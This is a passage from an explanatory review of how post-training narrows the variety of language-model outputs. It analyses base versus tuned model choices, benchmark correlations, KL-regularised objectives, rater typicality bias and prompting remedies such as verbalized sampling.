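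Ansari's exact probabilities show that a single base distribution poorly predicts what the tuned model will choose. Among 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models choosing a number from 1 to 30, the most likely number stayed the same after tuning in only three pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability slightly below 1 in 30, but the tuned version chose it more than 99.9% of the time. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favoured 17, at 17.8%, but the tuned version chose 15 in 99.3% of cases and almost never chose 17.

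Tuning likewise strengthened one broader habit that the base models already had and introduced another. Base models chose the lowest and highest permitted numbers only 30% to 60% as often as the numbers between them, and tuned models almost never chose them. But the base models did not avoid round numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, they picked multiples of ten 92% as often as they would have if every number were equally likely, while the typical tuned model almost never picked them.

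A defender of the pretraining view could answer that Ansari gave each base model only one prompt, and that another might have brought out a preference for 17 or a dislike of round numbers. That is possible, but this reply makes the view hard to refute. A base model that spreads its choices evenly gives every number some probability, so any favourite that emerges from post-training could be described as already present. The view is informative only if it lets us predict which of the base model's habits will become dominant.

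### A lost ability or a changed default

A model that always answers 7 may be unable to give any other answer, or it may give one when the prompt calls for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. A model can have a narrow default and still follow such instructions perfectly.

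Jang and colleagues found a gap between what GPT-4o can describe and what it does. They gave it seven target distributions over a few options and called it 200 times for each. For each target, it gave the same option in over 94% of calls. With a 70/30 split, it always gave the likelier option, and when they swapped the odds, it always gave the other one. It used the stated odds to pick a single best answer instead of sampling from the distribution. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it usually gave 42, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

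When asked to describe the distribution in one reply, the model had an average error (total variation distance) of 0.03. Eight ways of asking for one sample at a time gave errors between 0.43 and 0.52. However, the prompts for these target distributions stated the odds, so describing a distribution required little more than repeating the odds.

Opinion surveys are a better test, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play 100 people with different backgrounds answering 100 survey questions, and compared the totals with real results. The error was 0.46, but fell to 0.22 when they asked once for the overall distribution of answers. That is still large, but the model evidently has information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers don't show. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model to state probabilities, draws on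 the same kind of information.

Varying the prompt from call to call recovers some of the spread. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the background description, the survey error fell to 0.36. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real one, so the added variation was not just noise. Varying only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had little effect.

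The random-string method that helped models at Rock Paper Scissors also helped GPT-4o choose between options with unequal probabilities. Misaki and Akiba measured how closely its choices matched the target probabilities, with zero being a perfect match. On an uneven choice between two options, GPT-4o scored 0.117 without the random string, the same as always choosing the likelier option of a 70/30 split, and 0.010 with it. On an uneven choice among nine options, the method lowered its score from 0.290 to 0.034.

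This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o work through a sampling algorithm and still measured an error of 0.48. They blame the random number the algorithm needs, which the model picks as badly as any other. A long string avoids that problem because biases in its characters partly cancel. Suppose each character's numerical code is even 75% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is even 62.5% of the time, and the sum of ten is even 50.05% of the time. So a model that picks each character with a bias can still make a nearly fair choice if the prompt gives it a procedure for combining them.

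These results suggest that much of the narrowing is a change in the models' default behavior. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also supports this view. It reports that post-trained models given a vague request, such as to think of a food, seem to settle on a topic before writing the first word. When the researchers started the answer with text about a different topic, the entropy of the model's output rose. Alternatives may have become available again, though unexpected text alone might also make a model less certain.

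Dierking and colleagues show that training can change more than a model's default behaviour and also damage its ability to follow instructions. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable answers reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of each model on examples that all favoured one side and another copy on examples that all favoured the other.

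With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This was true for both sides of all six pairs, even when the original model leaned the other way. Training data can therefore reverse a model's default, at least when both answers were already plausible. This limits how far the "amplified but not introduced" view can apply.

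With more training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side. To test whether a model was unable to follow the instruction or could follow it but didn't, Dierking and colleagues showed it both answers and asked which one expressed a given value. On most questions where steering failed, the model failed this test too. On a smaller group of questions, it recognised the right answer but did not give it.

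They then briefly trained the most heavily trained Llama models, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the ability inaccessible without erasing it, although similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may have helped. Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different distributions, also aims to make models easier to steer.

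The experiment shows that further training can turn a changed default into a lost ability, but it exaggerates what happens in practice. Developers don't normally train on examples that all favour one side of a single question, and Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up doesn't represent deployed models. Some of their models could also still argue for the opposite side in free-form text after they had stopped choosing it on multiple-choice questions.

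### Why the default matters to someone who asks once

Whether an ability is gone or merely unused matters a great deal to a developer, because an unused ability is probably easier to restore, but it makes little difference to a user who asks once and takes the answer. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, the model may still have been able to produce every image it could before after one extra example of the favourite, but the chance of getting any other image fell from 61% to 31%.

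The alignment tax should exclude any narrowing already present in the base model but include what post-training adds. In Ansari's tests, the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave the number it was most likely to choose from 1 to 30 a probability of 4.5%, not far above the 3.3% expected from a uniform choice. The tuned model's preference was much stronger, which makes its choice more predictable even if that preference was latent in the base model.

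The harm is greater across many users than for any one of them. If 30 students each ask for a metaphor about time, and the assistant answers "river" 87% of the time, about 26 of them will get a river. As with the poems that all began with "Softly", people notice the sameness only when they compare answers. A student could ask for a less common metaphor, and the model might well provide one, but only a student who already suspects that rivers are common would think to ask.

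## What a correlation between benchmarks and other tasks can show

West and Potts's evidence for an "effective trade-off" is a scatter plot in which models with higher benchmark scores tend to do worse on tasks that need unpredictability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the pattern depends on the choice of models and benchmarks.

### What the scatter plot compares

Each point on the plot is one model, placed horizontally by its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard and vertically by its score on one of the number tests or games. The leaderboard is a ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. For the ten-number sequences, West and Potts compared how often each count of repeats occurred with how often it should have, squared the differences and reversed the sign, so that a higher score is better.

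West and Potts plot ten models: the Llama 3.1 base model and its four post-trained versions, each at 8B and 70B. The base models do best on the tasks but score lower than the post-trained models on the leaderboard. West and Potts give no correlation coefficient, slope or margin of error for the plot.

### Rank correlations with and without the base models

Published benchmark scores allow an estimate of the missing coefficient. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, a page by Ai2, the research institute that made Tulu 3, describes the final 8B Tulu model and lists averages over 12 tests for all eight post-trained models. These 12 tests differ from the leaderboard's six, though the two sets overlap.

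The table combines those averages with West and Potts's game scores. Neither source made this calculation. Ai2's page has no averages for the base models, so the calculation assumes that each ranks below every post-trained model of its size. The 70B base model could still rank anywhere among the 8B post-trained models, so the figures for all ten models are ranges.

| Models compared | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide and Seek |
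|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.41 to −0.12 | −0.56 to −0.27 |
| Eight post-trained | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Five at 8B, with base | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Four post-trained at 8B | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Five at 70B, with base | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Four post-trained at 70B | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Without the two base models, the correlation disappears in Rock Paper Scissors and nearly disappears in Hide and Seek. So most of the pattern across all ten models comes from the difference between base and post-trained models. Among the post-trained models, there is little sign that those with higher benchmark scores play worse.

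The correlations are more negative within each size because larger models have higher benchmark scores and are often somewhat better at the games too, which hides part of the pattern when sizes are pooled. *Adding Evaluation Results*, by the automated account leaderboard-pr-bot, lists a leaderboard average of 38.72 for the 70B Tulu-SFT and 25.88 for the 8B Tulu-Full. The 70B model also beats the 8B one at both games. Comparing models of the same size removes this effect but leaves only four post-trained models in each group. With four models, a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur one time in six even if benchmark scores and game scores were unrelated.

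With so few models, the choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Across the four post-trained 70B models, the rank correlation with Rock Paper Scissors is exactly −1 for MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and exactly +1 for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These rankings are fragile because several of the benchmark differences are under one point, but a conclusion about benchmarks in general shouldn't depend on which one a researcher picks.

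The correlation also depends on how randomness is measured. If West and Potts had plotted how evenly the ten-number sequences used each number, the correlation with Ai2's averages across the eight post-trained models would have been +0.71. They had good reason to plot repeats instead, since a sequence that never repeats a number uses the numbers evenly but is not random.

### What ten related models can establish

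Ten points leave a wide margin of error even under ideal conditions. Suppose the correlation were −0.6. The standard way to find a 95% interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and then convert back. For n = 10,

- the converted correlation is −0.693;
- the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378;
- the interval runs from −1.434 to 0.048, which converts back to −0.89 to 0.05.

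The data would therefore be consistent with a very strong negative relation or with none.

This calculation also assumes that the ten models are independent draws from a larger population, but they came from only two sets of pretrained weights. The three Tulu versions at each size also share an SFT stage, so any quirk in the SFT data could affect all three. If the ten models carried only as much information as six independent ones, the interval would widen to −0.95 to 0.41. Sampling more answers from each model wouldn't help, because that reduces the error in each point without adding new recipes.

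A correlation can also come entirely from the difference between base and post-trained models. Suppose two base models score lower on benchmarks and higher on randomness than eight post-trained models, and the group averages are three within-group standard deviations apart on each measure. Even if the two scores were unrelated within each group, their correlation across all ten models would be about −0.59. Post-training would have changed both scores, but among the post-trained models, benchmark scores would not help predict randomness.

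If post-training caused both the gain on benchmarks and the loss on other tasks, the loss is real. But a trade-off in the stronger sense implies that a recipe with a smaller gain could have had a smaller loss, and that a larger gain would bring a larger loss. Comparing base and post-trained models can't test that, because the comparison has only two levels, with and without post-training.

### A leaderboard that rewards instruction following

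The horizontal axis is also a problem because one of the leaderboard's six tests is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Base models haven't been trained to follow instructions, so post-training will almost inevitably raise their IFEval scores.

IFEval also has more influence on the average than its one-sixth weight suggests. The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. A model that answers 36.6% of four-option questions correctly therefore scores (36.6 − 25)/75, or 15.5%. IFEval has no guessing rate to subtract, and post-trained models often score far higher on it than on the other tests. The 8B Tulu-Full scored 82.55 on IFEval and between 6.26 and 20.23 on the other five, so 53% of its total points came from IFEval.

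Hugging Face's results table lets us separate IFEval from the other tests for five pairs of base and chat models from Yi, a model family made by the Chinese company 01.AI. The changes below are in leaderboard points.

| Base model and its chat version | Six-test average | IFEval | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 34B | +7.7 | +32.3 | +2.8 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | +7.4 | +31.1 | +2.6 |
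| Yi-1.5 6B | +6.0 | +25.3 | +2.2 |
| Yi 34B | +1.9 | +16.5 | −1.1 |
| Yi 6B | +0.5 | +5.0 | −0.4 |

In the three Yi-1.5 pairs, IFEval accounted for about 70% of the gain in the average, and competition mathematics accounted for most of the rest. In the two older pairs, the average rose only because of IFEval, and without it the chat models scored slightly worse than their base models. A plot of the full leaderboard average would not show this decline, because all five chat models improve on their base models when IFEval is included.

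The order of two models in West and Potts's plot depends on whether the benchmark average includes IFEval. *Adding Evaluation Results*, by the Hugging Face user T145, lists a leaderboard average of 25.62 for the 8B Tulu-DPO, just below Tulu-Full's 25.88. Without IFEval, Tulu-DPO would lead by 14.69 to 14.55. Tulu-DPO also plays both games better at 8B. The pair therefore fits the idea of a trade-off if the average includes IFEval and contradicts it otherwise, though the two averages differ by less than 0.3 points in either case.

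Following instructions is a real ability that people want from assistants. A correlation that depends on IFEval might still reveal a conflict between following instructions and being unpredictable. But calling that a conflict between unpredictability and benchmark performance in general would be misleading, because most readers would take benchmark performance to include knowledge and reasoning.

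Any leaderboard average depends on which tests its creators chose. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places when Hugging Face replaced an earlier set of tests with these harder ones. It would be safer to report the correlation for each test separately and see whether the sign stays the same.

### How the sign can flip

Pooling models from different generations can hide a loss from post-training. Binz and colleagues found that newer Qwen base models predict people's choices better, but that instruction tuning also reduces this ability more in newer models. Newer models generally score higher on benchmarks too. Across all these models, higher benchmark scores could therefore correlate with better predictions of people's choices, even though post-training made every model's predictions worse.

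The next table shows how. The loss in each row is the average d that Binz and colleagues report for that generation. All the other numbers are invented, including the eight benchmark points that post-training adds in each generation.

| Generation | Base: benchmark | Base: predicting people | Post-trained: benchmark | Post-trained: predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30 | 0.00 | 38 | −0.02 |
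| Qwen2.5 | 40 | 0.10 | 48 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 | 50 | 0.25 | 58 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 60 | 0.40 | 68 | 0.24 |

In every row, post-training raises the benchmark score and lowers the score for predicting people. Yet across all eight models, the correlation between the two scores is +0.75. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The scores differ more between generations than they do before and after post-training, so the differences between generations determine the overall slope.

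Among the post-trained models, the newest has the highest benchmark score and is also the best choice for simulating survey respondents. But each post-trained model does this worse than its own base model. Only the comparison with the base model bears on the alignment tax, because it shows what post-training did.

Studies that correlate tests across many unrelated models, as Hou and colleagues did with creative tasks, have the same limitation. They can't show what post-training does to any model, because the models also differ in size, age and pretraining data. A correlation in either direction therefore wouldn't establish or disprove an alignment tax. These studies are useful for deciding whether a new test measures something that existing tests miss.

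### Better tests of a trade-off

Comparing each post-trained model with its own base removes the effects of size and pretraining data, provided the two really share a base. Shapira and colleagues made this comparison for their 120 pairs. They tested the results with a count of wins and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference. This gives much stronger evidence of a loss than a correlation across unrelated models could. It doesn't show whether the loss is connected to any benchmark gain, because they measured only how well the models predicted people.

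A further study could measure both changes in every pair and plot the gain against the loss. If raising benchmark scores requires reducing unpredictability, the pairs with the largest gains should tend to have the largest losses. The gains vary enough to make this informative, since post-training added 15 times as many leaderboard points to Yi-1.5 34B as to Yi 6B. However, the two changes could grow together without one requiring the other, because heavier training might raise benchmark scores in one way and reduce unpredictability in another.

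Comparing saved versions from a single training run shows when each change happened. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, pass@256 fell by about 0.4 points for each point gained on the single-attempt score during the first five epochs, and by more than 11 points after that. Comparing only the base and final models would give the average decline per point gained, without showing that the decline became steeper after the fifth epoch.

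Researchers can also create intermediate models without any new training. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) averages the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

intermediate weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × instruct weights.

The weight-averaged model is the base model at λ = 0 and the instruct model at λ = 1. Jang and colleagues used the same kind of intermediate model to measure the growing error in random choices, and running benchmarks at each step as well would show how the two change together. If benchmark scores stopped rising at λ = 0.6 while unpredictability kept falling, the further loss of unpredictability would be unnecessary for the benchmark gains. However, a model made by averaging weights may differ from any model that ordinary training would produce.

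To combine results from many families, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for related observations. A simple version would be

task score = level for that base model + a × post-trained (1 or 0) + b × relative benchmark score + chance variation.

The relative benchmark score is a model's score minus the average for all models built from the same base. The coefficient a measures the loss that all post-trained models share, and b measures whether models with larger benchmark gains lose more. Because each base model has its own level, progress between generations can't produce the paradox in the Qwen example. Estimating b separately from a requires at least two post-trained versions of each base. West and Potts had these, but most studies of pairs don't.

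Allowing for related models can greatly change the stated certainty. Shapira and colleagues' 120 pairs come from 23 families, about five pairs per family. If the results of two pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.5, the 120 pairs would give about as much information on the average loss as 39 independent pairs. That would still be plenty to support a result as lopsided as theirs. The smaller effective sample would matter much more for estimating b, where the effect might be small.

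### The best attainable combinations

None of these designs directly tests the strongest claim, that benchmark scores can't rise unless unpredictability falls. That claim is about the best combinations of scores that any training method could achieve, which economists call a frontier, so the average relation among existing models is only indirect evidence. A model is on the frontier of those tested if no other model scores higher on one measure and at least as high on the other.

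Among West and Potts's 70B models, Tulu-Full has a higher average than Llama-Instruct on Ai2's benchmarks (76.0 against 73.4) and also does better at both games, so Llama-Instruct is not on the frontier. Both were trained from the same base model, and Tulu-Full lost less of that model's ability at the games. Llama-Instruct's benchmark average therefore did not require such predictable play.

However, Ai2 chose the benchmarks and developed Tulu 3 partly to do well on them. Llama-Instruct scores higher than Tulu 3 on MMLU, 85.3 to 83.1, so it might be on the frontier if MMLU were the only benchmark.

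A single model that kept its base model's unpredictability and had an assistant's benchmark scores would refute the strongest claim about the frontier, that no model can have both. Models that fail to do both cannot prove that claim, however many there are, because a new training recipe might succeed. Ten models from two recipes leave most possible recipes untested.

### What still points to a trade-off

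The best evidence for a trade-off in West and Potts's results comes from the successive Tulu versions. Each stage started from the previous one, so the comparison holds pretraining constant. It also leaves out the base models, which had different prompts. The table shows how Ai2's benchmark average and West and Potts's game scores changed at each step.

| Step | Benchmark average | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide and Seek |
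|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: SFT to DPO | +4.0 | −9.5 | −31.8 |
| 8B: DPO to Full | +0.4 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| 70B: SFT to DPO | +3.3 | −12.7 | −36.4 |
| 70B: DPO to Full | +0.1 | +0.4 | −3.4 |

At both sizes, the step with the larger benchmark gain also had the larger loss in both games. A trade-off would produce this pattern, and neither model size nor the difference between base and post-trained models can explain it. The same pattern appears in the comparison with Meta's recipe. Tulu-SFT has the lowest benchmark average of the four post-trained models at each size, and it usually loses the least unpredictability. The main exception is Hide and Seek at 8B, where Llama-Instruct lost slightly less.

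However, a single test, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for 44% of the benchmark gain from SFT to DPO at 8B and 58% at 70B. In this test, another model judges which of two answers is better. DPO trains a model to give preferred answers, so AlpacaEval 2 measures what DPO trains directly, much as IFEval does for instruction tuning. Some other scores fell at the same step. At 70B, the score on DROP, a reading comprehension test on which InstructGPT's performance also fell, dropped from 77.2 to 74.1.

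The step from SFT to DPO also changed both the training data and the training objective, so we can't tell from the table whether the benchmark gain required the loss on other tasks or whether DPO happened to cause both. Training several versions from the same SFT model, changing one part of the recipe at a time, could separate these explanations.

### Models without a public base version

Each comparison within a pair needs a base model, which the developers of leading closed models don't release. Outsiders can compare a closed assistant with its successor, but the two may differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison can mislead in the same way as pooling the Qwen generations.

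Even open models can't always be compared with their base versions, because a developer may publish a large post-trained model without its base. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes. The model that best predicted people in their study was Qwen2.5-72B, from an older generation. Some recent families do allow a direct comparison. Oh and colleagues, for example, tested the 31B version of Gemma 4 alongside its base. But few of the leading models of 2026 have a base version that outside researchers can test.

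The loss from alignment may depend on model size. Shapira and colleagues compared how well base and aligned models' predictions correlated with people's decisions. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation rose from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. It rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated simple games. Their largest models had a little over 70 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the loss persists in much larger ones. The developers of those larger models could find out, since they have the base versions and can save as many intermediate versions as they like.

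## What in post-training causes the narrowing

The Tulu 3 results can't show whether the training data or the objective caused the losses between SFT and DPO. Researchers have proposed three main causes of narrowing: the objective, the tastes of the people who rate answers, and the example answers models learn from. These causes act at different stages of training, so comparing stages can help separate them.

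### The answers that the objective favours

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, as Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, sets out. It combines a high average reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let q(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training maximises the average of

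R(y) − β log(p(y) / q(y))

over answers drawn from the trained model. The average of log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible p follows in three steps:

- R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), so the expression above equals −β log(p(y) / [q(y) exp(R(y)/β)]).
- Let Z be the sum of q(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z gives probabilities that add up to one, G(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z. The objective is then −β times the KL divergence between p and G, plus β log Z.
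- Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is smallest when p = G.

So G is the ideal trained model from the earlier account of RLHF.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether this ideal model gives varied answers. They argue that with common settings it doesn't, so a model can collapse because training worked as intended. Comparing two answers removes Z from the formula:

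log of new ratio = log of old ratio + reward gap ÷ β.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ideal model gives the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as often. The lower-reward answer effectively disappears, even though a gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the reward model.

A larger β keeps more variety, but it also keeps more bad answers and rarely makes the good ones equally likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the starting model gives one good answer with a probability of 1.7% and another with 0.26%, and their rewards are 0.75 and 1 respectively. The ideal model gives both equally often only if β is about 0.132. At 0.15 it still gives the first answer slightly more often, while at 0.01 it gives the second about ten billion times as often as the first.

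*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. However, its proof shows only that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be as low as 10^−43, which is too low for the answer to appear in practice.

### When every correct answer earns the same reward

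In RLVR, all correct answers usually get the same reward, so the ideal model keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because a rare correct answer can never become as likely as a common one. But it also means the ideal model is exactly as varied among correct answers as the starting model, so the formula explains why RLVR doesn't add variety among them, but not why it would remove any.

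Their own experiment shows that real training does remove it. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. At the ideal ratio, some 2s should have survived unless they were extremely rare at the start. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed the starting model's preference, which the formula rules out.

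Learning from samples probably accounts for the difference. Suppose the model writes "1" in 60% of attempts, "2" in 20% and something invalid in the rest. The algorithm then rewards "1" three times as often as "2", and in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning this raises the model's score for "1" three times as fast. Luck in the early batches could make a run favour "2" instead, and a weak KL penalty would do little to correct it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only opposing that pressure.

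GX-Chen and colleagues then raised the rewards for rarer correct answers so that the ideal model would give all correct answers equally often. In many runs, the model kept giving both numbers as answers. Because the model and the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the objective can cause narrowing, at least in a small task.

Another proposed cause is the direction of the KL divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a "mode-seeking" version, which concentrates probability on part of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted this way to two peaks ends up on one of them, but a language model is flexible enough to cover both. They attribute the narrowing to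 the shape of the target instead.

Many RLVR recipes now omit the KL penalty, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. Without the penalty (β = 0), a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand different correct answers. The objective then neither requires nor prevents collapse, so whether a model collapses depends on the starting model and the training process.

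### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model it as

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability),

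where α is the strength of the bias and the old probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

If several answers are equally good, only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is three times β, so the power is 4. The fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, which rescale to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. This is equivalent to sampling whole jokes at a temperature of 1/4. Without the bias, the ideal model would keep the original probabilities.

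Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in probability raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

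But matching answers on correctness doesn't fully control for quality. A clearer or better-organised answer may be more probable under a base model and also deserve its higher score. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets. That test didn't control for quality at all, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so the results can't isolate a human preference for familiar text.

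The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a power of 6.7 without adjusting for length, but the correct power for answers of 100 tokens is 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1), or 1.057. The bias could still have a large effect. If one of two equally good answers has an average log-probability 0.5 higher per token, the bias multiplies its advantage by exp(0.57 × 0.5/0.1), or about 17.

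If typicality bias acted alone, the starting model's most likely answer among equally good ones should stay the most likely after tuning, because raising probabilities to a power above one doesn't change their order. But in Ansari's random-number tests, where every number was an equally good choice, tuning usually changed the most likely number. The different prompts may have contributed, but the change could also come from the examples used for SFT or from an arbitrary preference in the reward model, magnified by a small β.

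Raters' bias toward familiar answers fits best as an explanation where a base model already had a latent tendency to converge, as Fortier and colleagues argue, and raters then rewarded the familiar answer. It can't directly explain narrowing during SFT, which uses no ratings, or during RLVR, where a program checks the answers. It could affect SFT indirectly if the example answers came from a model trained on people's preferences.

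### Asking for five answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes with their corresponding probabilities. In their example, five ordinary requests all produced the same joke, while the new prompt produced five different ones.

The reasoning is that even a model that always gives its single most likely response can offer several answers if that response is a list. If the list includes probabilities, it can in principle reproduce the base model's whole distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a list could exist, but not that a trained model will write it, so the evidence for the method has to come from its results.

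They tested it on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt, using models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diversity score below is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning and 100 if they are unrelated.

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
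| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for several answers at once, which accounted for 66% of the total gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Asking for probabilities as well added less. Human raters, who scored the variety of pairs of answers from 1 to 4, also saw an improvement. Their average for poems rose from 1.90 with one answer per request to 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with lists that included probabilities.

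Another model's quality scores fell slightly, from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems and from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories. Versions of the prompt with step-by-step reasoning or several turns avoided the drop for poems. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

The variety also helped in training. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with worked solutions from another model. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three tests was 27.2% without this training, 26.1% when GPT-4.1 had written one problem per request, and 32.7% when GPT-4.1 had written five per request, with a probability for each.

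These results add to the evidence that much of the narrowing is a change in the model's default outputs, but they don't show that typicality bias caused it. The prompt could produce the same improvement whatever had narrowed the default, as long as the model could still produce the alternatives. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that the prompt increased variety in a model that had been through SFT but not yet RLHF, a stage at which typicality bias could have had at most an indirect effect.

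### The same stages with different data

Karouzos and colleagues compared stages of training using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These included the base model, three versions from the Think line, which reasons before answering, and three from the general-purpose Instruct line. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

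The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions of value. The table shows the effect of reinforcement learning alongside the earlier figures for SFT and DPO, all in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
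| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's data had about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues believe that using data from only two models made Think's answers more alike. SFT trains a model to give each answer as often as the training data does, so a model trained on narrow data gives a narrow range of answers. If the data contained die rolls in equal proportions, an ideally trained model would give each number equally often.

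The best evidence that SFT alone can't explain the narrowing is that it reduced diversity in one case and restored some of it in another. After SFT, Think had only 38% of the base model's diversity. The table doesn't show that Instruct's SFT started from this Think model rather than the base model. Training on Instruct's broader data then raised diversity to 62% of the base model's.

However, the two datasets differ in tasks and format as well as sources, and the two rounds of SFT had different starting points. Karouzos and colleagues compared published models rather than training their own, so they couldn't vary only the number of teachers. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

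DPO may have removed little variety from Think because Think had little left by then, whereas Instruct still had more. If a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair will both be close to its usual answer, so DPO has less difference between them to amplify.

The RL-Zero results don't prove that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also learned much less than Instruct and Think. A training run that barely changes a model will also preserve its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The type of reward also mattered. RL-Zero kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for writing working code.

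### Taking away the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because its written reasoning leads it to the same conclusion every time. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer at once. Variety recovered little, while accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval and by 32% on the coding test HumanEval. The largest increase in variety they mention was on story writing, where the diversity score rose by 0.046, after training had reduced it from 0.54 to about 0.20.

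They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use alone can't repair it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because they tested only one such change, and Zhang and colleagues recovered a good deal of variety in other models just by asking for several answers.

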